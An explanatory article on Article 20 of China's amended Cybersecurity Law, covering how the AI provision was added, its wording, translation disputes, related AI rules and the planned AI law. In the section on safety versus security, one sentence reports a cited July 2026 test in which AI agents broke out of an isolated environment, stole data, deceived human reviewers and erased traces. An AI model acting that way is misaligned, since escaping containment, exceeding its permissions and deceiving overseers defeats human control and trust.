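# Article 20 of China's Cybersecurity Law: State Support for AI and Safety Supervision

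## How an AI article was added to the Cybersecurity Law

Article 20 is the first provision on artificial intelligence in China's Cybersecurity Law, the country's basic statute on network security. Its first paragraph commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms for AI, monitoring its risks and supervising its safety. The second paragraph supports using AI to defend networks. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, adopted the article on 28 October 2025 as part of a wider amendment, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

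The Cybersecurity Law was passed in November 2016 and took effect in June 2017. It covers the building, running and use of networks in mainland China. Most of its duties fall on "network operators", which include the owners and managers of networks and anyone who provides services over them. They must keep network logs for at least six months, prepare for attacks, check the real identity of their users and stop banned content from spreading. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as the systems behind energy, transport and finance, have heavier duties and must store personal information and important data inside the country. The lawyer Fang Yu (2026) points out in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* that the law was also the first in China with rules on data security and personal information. Each subject got its own statute in 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information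 Protection Law.

The full NPC meets once a year, so its Standing Committee passes most laws. A bill usually goes through two or three readings. Between readings, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee revises the text and reports on the changes, while the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's professional drafting office, gathers comments and explains the bill to the press. Regulators often help draft bills too. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a legislative history from a site that tracks the NPC, lists the Legislative Affairs Commission and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as the two principal drafters of the 2025 amendment. The second is a Communist Party office that also serves as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator.

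Most of the amendment is unrelated to AI, and ten of its fourteen items revise the chapter on legal liability. Regulators can now immediately fine operators that neglect their basic security duties; previously, they had to issue a warning and an order to correct the fault first. The top fine for critical infrastructure operators rises from 1 million yuan to 10 million (about US$1.43 million) where the consequences are especially grave, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The authorities can also pursue anyone abroad who endangers China's cybersecurity in any way, whereas the old text covered only those who harmed critical infrastructure. Sellers of uncertified network equipment face new penalties. Other changes link the law to the newer data statutes. For instance, operators that handle personal information must also comply with the Civil Code and the Personal Information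 Protection Law.

### Three drafts without AI

The revision initially focused on fines. The Cyberspace Administration opened a first draft for public comment from 12 to 29 September 2022. Duan, Cai and Jin, of the law firm Han Kun, summarised it at the time as a plan for stricter liability, more uniform penalties and better coordination with the 2021 data laws. ChatGPT would not be released for another two months, and few people would have expected the revision to include an article on AI.

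The regulator published the second draft on 28 March 2025 and took comments until 27 April. Although generative AI was by then a prominent subject across Chinese policy, the draft's aim had hardly changed from the first. Mayer Brown's *China Proposes Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes higher penalties aligned with those in the two data laws.

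The bill reached the Standing Committee for its first reading on 8 September 2025. That draft had no AI content, according to a timeline published with Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025). The official summary in Xinhua's *China mulls amendment to cybersecurity law to strengthen legal responsibilities* (2025) covers graded liability for different violations and alignment with three other statutes, but does not mention AI. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *China's top legislature issues draft cybersecurity law amendment for public comment* (2025) that the text mirrored the regulator's March draft.

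The legislature's papers support Caixin's account. In its report of 24 October, the Constitution and Law Committee recommended "adding a provision" on AI to the draft that the Standing Committee had seen in September. The day before, the spokesperson of the Legislative Affairs Commission had listed the AI content among four main changes made since the first reading. So the article entered the bill between 8 September and 23 October. Over the previous three years, the regulator had twice consulted the public on amending the law without proposing an AI article.

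### Who asked for it

After the first reading, the Legislative Affairs Commission sent the draft to provincial legislatures, central departments, research institutes, some NPC deputies and "grassroots legislative contact points", which are local offices that collect residents' views on bills. It also posted the draft online for comment from 12 September to 11 October. The Constitution and Law Committee reviewed the draft article by article on 28 September, with Cyberspace Administration officials attending, and met again on 15 October.

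Its report, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in full in *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, attributes the AI article to some members of the Standing Committee, local authorities and members of the public. They wanted the law to respond to the fast development and spread of AI, and asked for support for innovation, stronger infrastructure, risk prevention and the promotion of AI's "healthy development". As the committee summarised it, their request already combined promotion with caution, as Article 20 does, and more of it concerned promotion.

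The committee's account is hard to assess because it named no one and gave no numbers. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reports the Legislative Affairs Commission's announcement that 162 public comments came in after the first reading. Those comments concerned the whole draft, including fines, so the total does not show how many people wrote about AI. The committee said that government departments, Standing Committee members and the public had asked for better penalty rules, but it did not mention the departments in connection with AI. That suggests the push for the AI article came more from legislators and the provinces than from the ministries, though the difference may equally reflect drafting habit.

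The second reading opened on 24 October. The Constitution and Law Committee issued a further report on suggested revisions on 27 October, and the Standing Committee adopted the amendment the next day, with small changes to the wording of the AI article. The law was finished fifty days after the first-reading draft, which had no AI article. The public consultation on that draft had closed on 11 October, and the legislature held no other before the vote, so the public never had a formal chance to comment on the article's text.

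### The official explanation

Wang Xiang, the spokesperson of the Legislative Affairs Commission, presented the new article at a press conference on 23 October. He said AI is a strategic technology that is leading a new round of scientific and industrial change, and that integrating it deeply into the economy and society "will inject new momentum into advancing Chinese-style modernization", in the English wording of China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025). He then said that new technologies such as AI had brought new challenges to cybersecurity and that cybercrime was frequent. A summary of his remarks by the research firm China Policy adds that he spoke of unprecedented risks and cited instructions from Xi Jinping to steer AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction.

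Wang named no incident or type of AI system. The only danger he spelled out was online crime, which the Cybersecurity Law had dealt with since 2017. In its report on the second reading, Xinhua wrote that China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier, and that legislators regarded the new measures as crucial for that reason.

Wang called the AI article a *yuanzexing guiding* (原则性规定), or "provision of principle", according to CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025), a Chinese report of the press conference. China Policy translates the term as "framework provision". It describes an article that sets out principles and tasks and leaves concrete duties to other rules. For the liability rules, CCTV News reports, the legislature instead took a "small incision" approach, meaning narrow changes to particular rules rather than a rewrite. Those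 changes specify amounts in yuan. Caixin links the choice to add a short AI article to an existing law with the stalled plan for a comprehensive AI law.

At least one legislator was more demanding. Hao Ping, a member of the Standing Committee, called for a legislative framework that would make AI technologies comply with security standards, and for forward-looking assessments and continuous monitoring to promote "compliance, transparency and accountability", Xinhua reported in *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025). Article 20 includes risk monitoring and assessment among the state's tasks, but it does not mention transparency or accountability, or require AI systems to meet a given standard before or after release.

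After the amended law took effect, an official of the Cyberspace Administration's law bureau described the amendment as a response to practical concerns that makes explicit both the measures to support AI and the rules on its safety. Jin Xin (2026) reports these comments in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*. Jin adds that AI is both a new source of risk to networks and a new means of protecting them, a point Wang mostly leaves out. Article 20's second paragraph covers the use of AI to protect networks.

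### The Five-Year Plan and the new Article 3

While the bill was before the legislature, the Communist Party's Central Committee met from 20 to 23 October and adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's economic programme for 2026 to 2030. The government bases the plan on these recommendations. Point 14, on AI, calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and the use of AI across industry, culture, welfare and social governance. It also states that China must "strengthen governance over AI" and refine the relevant laws, policies, application standards and ethical codes.

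Point 14 of the Party's recommendations overlaps closely with Article 20, as both cover basic theory, algorithms, data, computing power and ethics. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on security-related trade controls, concludes in *中国サイバーセキュリティ法の改正について* (2025) that the amendment puts the recommendations into concrete form. The timing makes it doubtful that Article 20 was based directly on them. The Central Committee adopted the recommendations on the same day that Wang Xiang announced the AI article, eight days after the Constitution and Law Committee's last reported meeting on the bill. More likely, both texts drew on a Party policy that was already settled. The Constitution and Law Committee's report supports this explanation, since it lists carrying out the Central Committee's decisions as the first reason for amending the law. Article 20 also includes risk monitoring and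 assessment, which matter for safety and are missing from point 14.

The amendment added a second statement of principle, the new Article 3. It requires cybersecurity work to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party, follow the "holistic" view of national security, plan development and security together, and help make China a "cyber power". The holistic view is Xi's doctrine that national security covers economic, technological and social threats as much as military ones. According to the Standing Committee's report, some of its members had asked for the article so that the law would reflect Xi's thinking on cyber power.

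The part about development and security matters most for AI. Geopolitechs translates the Chinese verb, *tongchou* (统筹), as "coordinate". *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, renders it as "does overall planning for". The word for security, *anquan* (安全), also means safety. The formula ranks neither goal above the other and contains no rule for conflicts between them. The idea is not new to the law, which since 2016 has required the state to give equal weight to cybersecurity and "informatization", the spread of digital technology through the economy and society. The amendment moved that clause from Article 3 to Article 4. The new Article 3 restates the balance in the Party's current vocabulary and extends it to all cybersecurity work. Article 20 follows the same pattern for AI.

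"Cyber power" has a similar double meaning. It sounds like a term of defence, and CSET's translators note that others translate it as "cyber superpower". In the communiqué of the October Party meeting, which CISTEC quotes, it appears in a passage on industry, next to the aims of making China a power in manufacturing, product quality, space and transport. An article that directs cybersecurity work towards that goal is therefore aimed at a strong digital industry as well as safe networks.

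## What the article says, clause by clause

Article 20 has two sentences, each in its own paragraph. It is in the law's second chapter, "Support and Promotion of Cybersecurity", between an article on data technologies and one on publicity campaigns. In the 2016 law, Article 20 dealt with cybersecurity training, which Article 22 now covers. The table below gives the Chinese text clause by clause beside CSET's English translation.

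| Paragraph | Chinese text | CSET's translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 国家支持人工智能基础理论研究 | The state supports basic theoretical research in artificial intelligence (AI) |
| 1 | 和算法等关键技术研发, | and the research and development of key technologies such as algorithms; |
| 1 | 推进训练数据资源、算力等基础设施建设, | advances the construction of infrastructure such as training data resources and computing power; |
| 1 | 完善人工智能伦理规范, | improves AI ethical norms; |
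| 1 | 加强风险监测评估和安全监管, | strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision; |
| 1 | 促进人工智能应用和健康发展。 | and promotes the application and healthy development of AI. |
| 2 | 国家支持创新网络安全管理方式, | The state supports innovative approaches to cybersecurity management |
| 2 | 运用人工智能等新技术, | and the application of AI and other new technologies |
| 2 | 提升网络安全保护水平。 | to enhance cybersecurity protection capabilities. |

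The subject of both sentences is "the state", and neither contains *yingdang* (应当), "shall", the usual word for a duty in Chinese statutes. CSET's translation preserves this by writing that the state "supports" and "advances" in Article 20, whereas in Article 17 the central and provincial governments "shall" plan and increase investment in cybersecurity technology. Geopolitechs and the legal publisher LexisNexis China (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)*) both write that the state "shall support" AI research, which makes the article sound more binding than it does in Chinese.

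### Research, data and computing power

The opening clause covers research on basic theory and key technologies. Basic theory concerns how and why AI methods work, for example the mathematics of learning, and need not lead to a product. Key technologies are the parts that working systems depend on. The clause names only one, algorithms, which are the procedures by which a system learns from data or produces an answer. But the word *deng* (等), "such as" or "and so on", leaves the list open, so it could also include chips.

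Xinhua used similar vocabulary in its report on an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body. Xi Jinping told the session that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and "key core technologies", and called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. He wanted a system of AI hardware and software under China's own control, but Article 20 does not mention self-reliance. Xi also listed intellectual property, public finance and taxation among the policy tools for helping AI. The law's verb, "supports", leaves the choice of tools open.

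Under the next clause, the state "advances" the building of infrastructure, including computing power and training data. Computing power means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and training data is the text, images and other material from which models learn. By listing data as infrastructure, the law treats it as something the state should help to build up, not only something for companies to collect. The preceding article promotes the opening up of public data, so the two articles together could lead to government records being used as training data, though neither mentions that use. Article 20 does not settle whose data developers may use, and the amended law's rule on personal information, in Article 42, still applies to developers who are network operators.

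Some English versions of this clause are imprecise. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) has "the training of data resources", which describes an activity rather than a type of data. The University of Hong Kong's briefing *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025) omits "training" and refers only to data resources.

### Ethics, risk and supervision

For ethical norms, the clause uses the verb *wanshan* (完善), to improve or complete, which implies that norms already exist. Where the law also calls for a system to be set up, as with cybersecurity standards in Article 16, CSET's translation has "establishes and improves". Zou Xuegeng (2026), a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, makes a similar point about the whole amendment in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, arguing that it writes into law what regulators had learned from earlier rules on synthetic media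 and generative AI. The word for "norms", *guifan* (规范), can refer to binding rules or voluntary codes, and the clause does not specify which. It also does not define the norms' content or mention fairness, privacy or human control.

The risk clause covers monitoring, which means watching AI systems and their uses for signs of danger; assessment, which means judging how likely and how serious a danger is; and supervision, in which the authorities oversee those who build or run the systems. The clause does not repeat the term "AI", but it is most naturally read as being about AI because it sits between AI ethics and AI application. "Strengthens", like "improves", implies that some supervision already exists.

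Article 20 does not make clear who should do the monitoring and assessing, so the assessor of an AI system could be a ministry, the developer or an outside laboratory. The law is more exact about operators of critical information infrastructure, who must have their network security inspected and assessed at least once a year, either by their own staff or by a hired firm. This requirement appears in the 2016 text in *Translation: Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), from DigiChina, a Stanford-based project. The 2025 amendment changed only the number of the article that contains it.

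In a second article, *统筹发展和安全 立法积极回应技术变革* (2026), Fang Yu writes that this clause settles how to deal with risk and represents the basic approach of China's future AI governance. The text supports this claim only in general terms, because it does not specify what level of risk requires the authorities to act or what measures they should take.

Under the last clause of the paragraph, the state promotes AI's "application and healthy development". Healthy development, *jiankang fazhan* (健康发展), is a stock phrase in Chinese law and policy for growth that stays orderly and within the rules. Article 1 has used it since 2016 for the spread of digital technology. In the Chinese, "healthy" describes only "development", not "application". Geopolitechs reverses the order in its translation, "sound development and application", so English readers may think "sound" describes both.

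Grammatically, the clause as a whole could also be either one more task in the list or the purpose of everything before it. Zou leans towards the second reading, since he describes effective governance as supporting AI's application and healthy development. On that reading, ethics and supervision are partly ways to get AI into wider use.

### AI as a tool for protecting networks

Under the second paragraph, the state supports new ways of managing cybersecurity and the use of AI to protect networks. This use of AI could include software that spots unusual traffic or finds flaws before an attacker does.

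Most of this paragraph, including the commitment to defend networks with new technology, dates from the original 2016 law. Under the second paragraph of the old Article 18, in DigiChina's translation, the state already supported "innovative methods of cybersecurity management" and the use of "new network technologies" to improve protection. A second translation, hosted by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, also uses the phrase "new network technologies". The amendment removed this paragraph from the old Article 18, which became Article 19, and placed a reworked version in Article 20. The new version replaces "new network technologies" with "AI and other new technologies", which lists AI first and no longer limits the tools to network technologies.

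The paragraph's stated aim is cybersecurity protection, whatever the source of the threat. It therefore covers the use of AI against an ordinary computer virus, but not the use of one AI system to check another for unfair hiring decisions, a risk that has little to do with network security. Wei Ping's article for the news site Weilai Wang, *AI越“聪明”,网络安全越要“在线”* (2026), goes further than the text when it credits the paragraph with introducing the use of "AI to govern AI risk".

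Article 20 treats AI as an industry to build, a source of risk and a means of defence. A single system can be all three. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to detect intruders. The state supports the research behind the model and the bank's use of it, but also intends to supervise it, since an attacker might deceive the model or the model might lock out real customers. Article 20 does not specify whether anyone must assess such a model before the bank relies on it.

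### Safety or security

Translators disagree on how to translate *anquan jianguan* (安全监管), the last term in the risk clause. CSET uses "security supervision", LexisNexis China uses "security regulation", and Geopolitechs and Xinhua use "safety supervision". Xinhua's report on the second-reading draft has both "security risk monitoring" and "AI safety regulations" in one sentence.

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both security and safety. In English, security is mostly about attackers, such as people who steal a model, tamper with its training data or use it to break into a network. Safety also covers harm without an attacker, as when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice or an AI agent ignores its instructions.

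An English reader's idea of the article's scope can depend on the translation. CSET's introduction describes the amendment as supporting AI partly "to improve the security of AI programs themselves", which sounds like protection against hacking. A reader who sees "safety supervision" may instead expect the state to check whether advanced models behave as intended. The word translated as "regulation", *jianguan*, means oversight and management, but Xinhua's plural "regulations" suggests that the bill contained a body of AI rules.

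Chinese writers do not have to choose between "safety" and "security", because *anquan* means both. Xie Yongjiang (2026), in *全民合力守护智能时代网络安全*, calls Article 20 a special clause on AI *anquan*. The risks he lists include model theft and the poisoning of training data, which English speakers would call security problems, and fraud with cloned voices, which does not fit neatly under either word. He also describes a case that many English-speaking researchers would call a safety problem, a July 2026 test in the United States in which AI agents broke out of an isolated environment, stole data, deceived human reviewers and destroyed the traces.

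The broader reading fits the wording better, and "safety and security supervision" would be a clumsy but accurate translation. The clause on ethics has no obvious link to hacking, and the law does not limit "risk" to a particular kind. The article's setting gives some support to the narrower reading, because this is a law on network security and Article 11 requires technical measures to keep networks stable and to protect the integrity, secrecy and availability of data.

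### From the committee's wording to the final text

The Constitution and Law Committee recommended the AI article in its report of 24 October 2025, but the law adopted four days later worded it differently. In Geopolitechs' translation of the report, the state is to "innovate and enhance AI safety supervision" and monitor "safety risk". The law refers only to strengthening supervision and monitoring "risk", and it adds the word "application" to the closing phrase on AI's healthy development.

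Other evidence suggests that the text changed, though these differences alone do not prove it, because a committee report can paraphrase a draft. The same report sets out the new Article 3 and the new paragraph on personal information, and in Geopolitechs' translation both match the adopted versions word for word, so the committee was probably quoting its AI article exactly as well. The Legislative Affairs Commission spokesperson's summary of 23 October, as CCTV News reported it, also has "innovate and strengthen" (创新并加强) and lacks "application". The wording in Xinhua's two reports also changes, from "security risk monitoring" in the draft to "risk monitoring and assessment" in the adopted text. The change most likely came with the committee's further report on suggested revisions, which NPC Observer lists under 27 October.

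The second paragraph may have been added to the article at the same late stage, since neither the committee's recommendation nor the spokesperson's summary includes it. But they may also have omitted it because it mostly repeated existing law.

The changes have a small effect but lean towards promoting AI. Adding "application" makes the use of AI one of the article's aims, in line with the Politburo session of April 2025, which stressed application. Without "innovate", the article no longer implies new methods of supervising AI, though the drafters may simply have wanted to avoid repeating the verb *chuangxin* (创新), which the second paragraph uses for cybersecurity management. The shorter term "risk" is at least as broad as the one it replaced.

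Some pages present the committee's wording of Article 20 as the law. Geopolitechs does so in its introduction, although its translation of the amending decision further down the page is correct. A version that includes "innovate" in the supervision clause and lacks "application" comes from the committee's report. *以良法善治筑牢网络安全“法治基座”* (Li Heng and Chen Jun, 2026) summarizes the article loosely, adding algorithms to the law's list of infrastructure and "early warning" to its tasks of risk control.

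### What the text leaves out

Neither Article 20 nor any of the amendment's fourteen items defines AI, so the term could cover both a spam filter and the most capable language model.

Article 20 also names no responsible agency. Article 9 puts the cyberspace authorities in charge of coordinating cybersecurity work and gives the telecommunications and police authorities some supervisory duties. That division would cover AI where it affects network security, but it does not establish who should pay for basic research, build up training data or write ethical norms. Article 20 sets no budget or deadline for these tasks.

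Article 20 does not grade AI models by risk or single out especially dangerous ones, although the law grades other things by the harm at stake. CSET's notes explain that its network protection system has five ranks, ranging from networks where a successful attack would harm only individuals and organisations to those where it would threaten national security to an exceptionally severe degree. Critical information infrastructure is a further category with heavier duties. Article 20's call for risk monitoring applies in the same words to a translation app and to a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own.

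## What the article requires and which rules carry it out

Article 20 places no direct duty on companies, developers or users, because its only subject is the state. Its place in Chapter II (Articles 16 to 22) fits this reading, since that chapter mostly concerns what the state will encourage, such as standards, investment and training. The detailed duties of network operators begin in Chapter III.

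Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a legal directory's guide for companies, finds no detailed compliance obligations in the article, but says it raises AI governance to the level of statute and gives later AI rules a legislative basis. Similarly, *AI laws and regulation in China*, from the law firm CMS, describes the article only as a "legislative orientation" towards balancing AI's development and security.

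### Why the new fines do not apply

Most penalty clauses in the liability chapter, Articles 61 to 75, name the articles whose breach they punish. In CSET's translation, for instance, Article 61 sets fines for network operators that neglect the duties in Articles 23 and 27. No penalty clause names Article 20 or any other article in Chapter II.

Article 61 allows fines of up to 10 million yuan when neglect of security duties has exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. Articles 62 and 65 apply the same scale of fines to some other breaches, including installing malicious programs. Article 69 sets the same maximum for operators that fail to stop banned information from spreading, again only in exceptionally severe cases. A regulator could therefore fine an AI company 10 million yuan for breaching one of these duties, but not for falling short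 of the aims in Article 20.

Articles 70, 74 and 75 are more general. Article 70 puts "violations of this Law" on the offender's credit record, and Article 75 provides for civil liability when violations harm others. Both require a violation, and a private company can hardly violate a sentence about what the state supports. Article 74 is more applicable because it provides for disciplining officials who neglect their duties, but neglect would be hard to prove because Article 20 names no agency and sets no deadline.

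### What a chatbot company owes

Article 20 imposes no direct duties on a company that offers a chatbot to the public in China, but the company is a network operator because it provides a service over a network. Article 23 therefore requires it to put someone in charge of cybersecurity, guard against viruses and intrusions, and protect its data with measures such as backups and encryption. Article 27 requires it to have an emergency plan, deal promptly with vulnerabilities and report security incidents to the authorities.

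If the company neglected these duties and intruders stole many users' conversations, the regulator could fine it between 500,000 and 2 million yuan, because Article 61 gives large-scale data leakage as an example of severe consequences. An online shop with the same lapse would face the same fine, since this part of the law covers networks whether or not they run AI.

The chatbot's answers fall under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other departments issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 4 bans content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or the promotion of terrorism. It also requires effective steps against discrimination, from choosing training data to running the service. According to Legal 500, providers must use lawful training data, handle complaints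 and protect minors. Providers of services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file their algorithms with the regulator and, where applicable, complete a security assessment before launch.

The measures contain no fines of their own, so any fine has to come from another law, such as the Cybersecurity Law. PwC's briefing *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the regulators removed the fines that were in the April 2023 draft. Where existing laws set no penalty, the authorities first seek correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious.

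The labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, also require the company to mark AI-generated content with labels that users can see and with identifiers hidden in the file's metadata. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how. If the chatbot is designed as a companion, it must also follow rules in force since 15 July 2026. These cover services offering "continuous emotional interaction" and ban virtual partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from a group that studies AI safety in China.

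### What a laboratory owes for an unreleased model

A laboratory that trains a large model and keeps it in-house has far fewer duties. The generative AI measures do not apply to it, because their Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The labelling rules cover content as it reaches users and spreads across platforms, so they hardly apply while the model stays in-house.

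The laboratory is still a network operator, because its cluster of computers for training models fits the law's broad definition of a network. It must therefore protect the cluster against intruders, including any who want to steal the model. The Cybersecurity Law does not require the laboratory to test whether the model itself is dangerous.

However, China's new AI ethics review measures can apply to it. Ten departments issued them on a trial basis in a document dated 20 March 2026 and published on 2 April. They cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Organisations doing this work must set up an ethics committee, and project leaders must apply to it with a plan that includes data sources, test methods and a risk assessment. The committee normally decides within 30 days. Among other things,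 it considers whether users can control the system and whether the project has a plan for continuous monitoring. It usually checks approved projects at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

The first reviewers are thus the laboratory's own committee, or a service centre that it hires. Riskier work needs a second review by outside experts. The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (China Electronics News) lists three kinds:

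- systems joining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications able to mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

A general-purpose language model could fall under the second item. A model skilled at breaking into computers might not need outside review unless it also counted as a highly autonomous decision system for a dangerous setting.

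Article 26 of the ethics measures allows a project to skip the outside review if it is already subject to filing or licensing under rules such as those on generative AI, provided that those procedures cover ethics. A model that a company plans to release may therefore avoid a review that a similar research model needs.

### Instruments for each half of the article

The table matches the main programmes and rules to Article 20 by subject. Several of them are older than the article.

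| Part of Article 20 | Instrument | Date | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and application | "AI Plus" initiative | Introduced 2024; State Council opinions 2025 | No |
| Research and infrastructure | Public investment, including a national AI fund | Under way in October 2026 | No |
| Ethical norms | AI ethics review measures | March 2026 | Yes, on a trial basis |
| Risk monitoring and assessment | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | No |
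| Safety supervision | Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Yes |
| Safety supervision | Labelling measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | September 2025 | Yes |
| Safety supervision | AI companion measures | July 2026 | Yes |

"AI Plus" is the government's drive to spread AI through the economy. China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* (2025) traces it to the premier's annual report to the legislature in 2024. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on carrying it out. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin's *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) quotes the opinions' call for faster development of AI applications for productivity and companionship. Such opinions guide government bodies, so they don't require companies to use AI.

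The other main tool is funding. In October 2026, Caixin headlines reported that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about US$9 billion) had invested in a batch of projects. Another 800 billion yuan in state policy financing, for fields including AI and the digital economy, had been fully placed. The state did not need Article 20 to start "AI Plus", and the article guarantees no sum to any programme. So far, few binding rules carry out its provisions on training data and computing power, and the government still lists legislation on both as a task.

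All the binding instruments in the table belong to the safety half, which also includes voluntary guidance such as the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Version 2.0 of the framework has more than 30 measures covering the stages of an AI system's life, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. They include being able to return to an earlier version of a model during development, checking outside tools for flaws before deployment, and keeping logs during operation. Developers have to follow these measures only where a binding rule repeats them.

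TC260 has since replaced that version with Framework 3.0, which a September 2026 entry in the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covers. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the new framework extends to AI agents and open-source models. Mills also describes it as mandating controls, which is doubtful because it continues a series of voluntary guidance.

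China's national standards are mandatory if marked GB and voluntary if marked GB/T. Regulators often refer to GB/T standards when judging whether a company has complied with the law, so companies may feel pressure to follow them even without a legal duty to do so. Legal 500 reports that China issued 27 national standards on AI in 2025.

### New rules and enforcement in 2026

Chinese regulators usually begin a set of rules by listing the laws it is based on. If Article 20 had become an important legal basis, the 2026 AI rules would be the natural place to cite it.

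The AI companion measures, which five departments issued on 10 April, cite the Cybersecurity Law. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows the law first in a list that also includes the two data laws and a regulation protecting minors online. But Article 1 of the measures does not cite Article 20 specifically. The draft of 27 December 2025 also cited the law, five days before Article 20 took effect, as did the generative AI measures in 2023. Jia and Long of the law firm Han Kun, in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (2026), attribute this practice to the lack of a statute on AI, which means regulators have to rely on general laws.

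The ethics review measures carry out a task that Article 20 names, but their opening article cites the Science and Technology Progress Law and two earlier documents on research ethics, not the Cybersecurity Law. The measures mention the Cybersecurity Law only in Article 32, as one of several laws under which the authorities can punish breaches. That law imposes fines for breaches of specific duties, so a laboratory that skipped an ethics review but kept its network secure might not be fined under it.

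Legal 500 may be right that Article 20 can support later rules, but neither of these two sets visibly depends on it, and the regulators could probably have issued both without it. They took two more steps within a few weeks that spring, according to Duan, Wang, Hong and colleagues in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026). These were a system of standards for humanoid robots and draft rules on digital humans (AI-driven virtual characters). In May the industry ministry began piloting AI ethics review in selected provinces, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports.

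Enforcement has also increased. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, Legal 500 reports. Its targets included services that had not completed the required filings, poor control of training data, missing labels and false AI-generated information. In June the regulator opened a platform where the public can report violations. Mills lists the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI among the apps sanctioned for breaking the labelling rules. These cases concern duties in the specific rules, not Article 20.

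### The comprehensive AI law

A single national AI statute could create the duties, regulator and penalties that Article 20 lacks. The government has planned one since 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023) reports that the State Council released its annual legislative plan on 6 June that year. The plan lists 17 bills to submit to the NPC Standing Committee and, separately, bills still in preparation, including a draft AI law. The National Law Review reports that the 2024 plan again described the draft as in preparation.

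The AI law was dropped from the State Council's legislative plan in 2025. The plan names 16 bills to submit and 25 in preparation, none of them an AI law, and keeps only a general promise to promote legislative work for AI's development. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) said only that the law had not moved up in priority. Five months after the plan, the legislature added Article 20. This timing is consistent with Caixin's link between the article and the stalled law but does not prove it.

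The government became more definite on 11 May 2026, when it released a new plan promising to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the sound development of AI". Zhang, in *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean for future*, calls this the first official confirmation that China was drawing up a comprehensive law. The government also promised better legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, which would give the infrastructure clause of Article 20 some of the rules it lacks.

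The legislature has been more cautious. Zhang writes that it listed AI legislation for review for a third year running, but the NPC Standing Committee's 2026 plan puts it in the lowest of three groups. The first two groups contain 34 bills for continued or first review. The third, which includes AI, covers subjects that the relevant bodies should research and draft laws on, with review "as circumstances allow". The plan refers only to legislative projects on AI's healthy development and does not name an AI law. In March 2026, the Standing Committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, also promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions for 2026* (2026).

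The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, has pushed harder for AI legislation. On 31 July it promised to speed up work on an "Artificial Intelligence Law", according to the technology site IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Caixin reports that on 3 November commission official Wang Ruomeng said China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. He also promised safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle. The remarks Caixin quotes give no date for a bill, and Caixin noted that China still had no national AI statute.

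Scholars have proposed AI laws before any official draft has appeared. Legal 500 describes one proposal, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, that would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University published a much shorter "basic law", which would leave most details to later rules. Of these proposals, it is the closest to Article 20 in form, but according to Concordia AI's summary it would also ban some uses of AI, define high-risk activities and give developers, providers and users separate duties. Concordia AI also found two state media articles from that month arguing that conditions for a unified law were "not ripe", because a fixed statute could not keep up with the technology.

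## How commentators read the balance between promotion and safety

Few commentators have written about Article 20 at length. Law firms mostly give it a paragraph in briefings about the new fines, and news reports quote a clause or two. The clauses they quote strongly influence whether readers see the article as industrial policy or as regulation.

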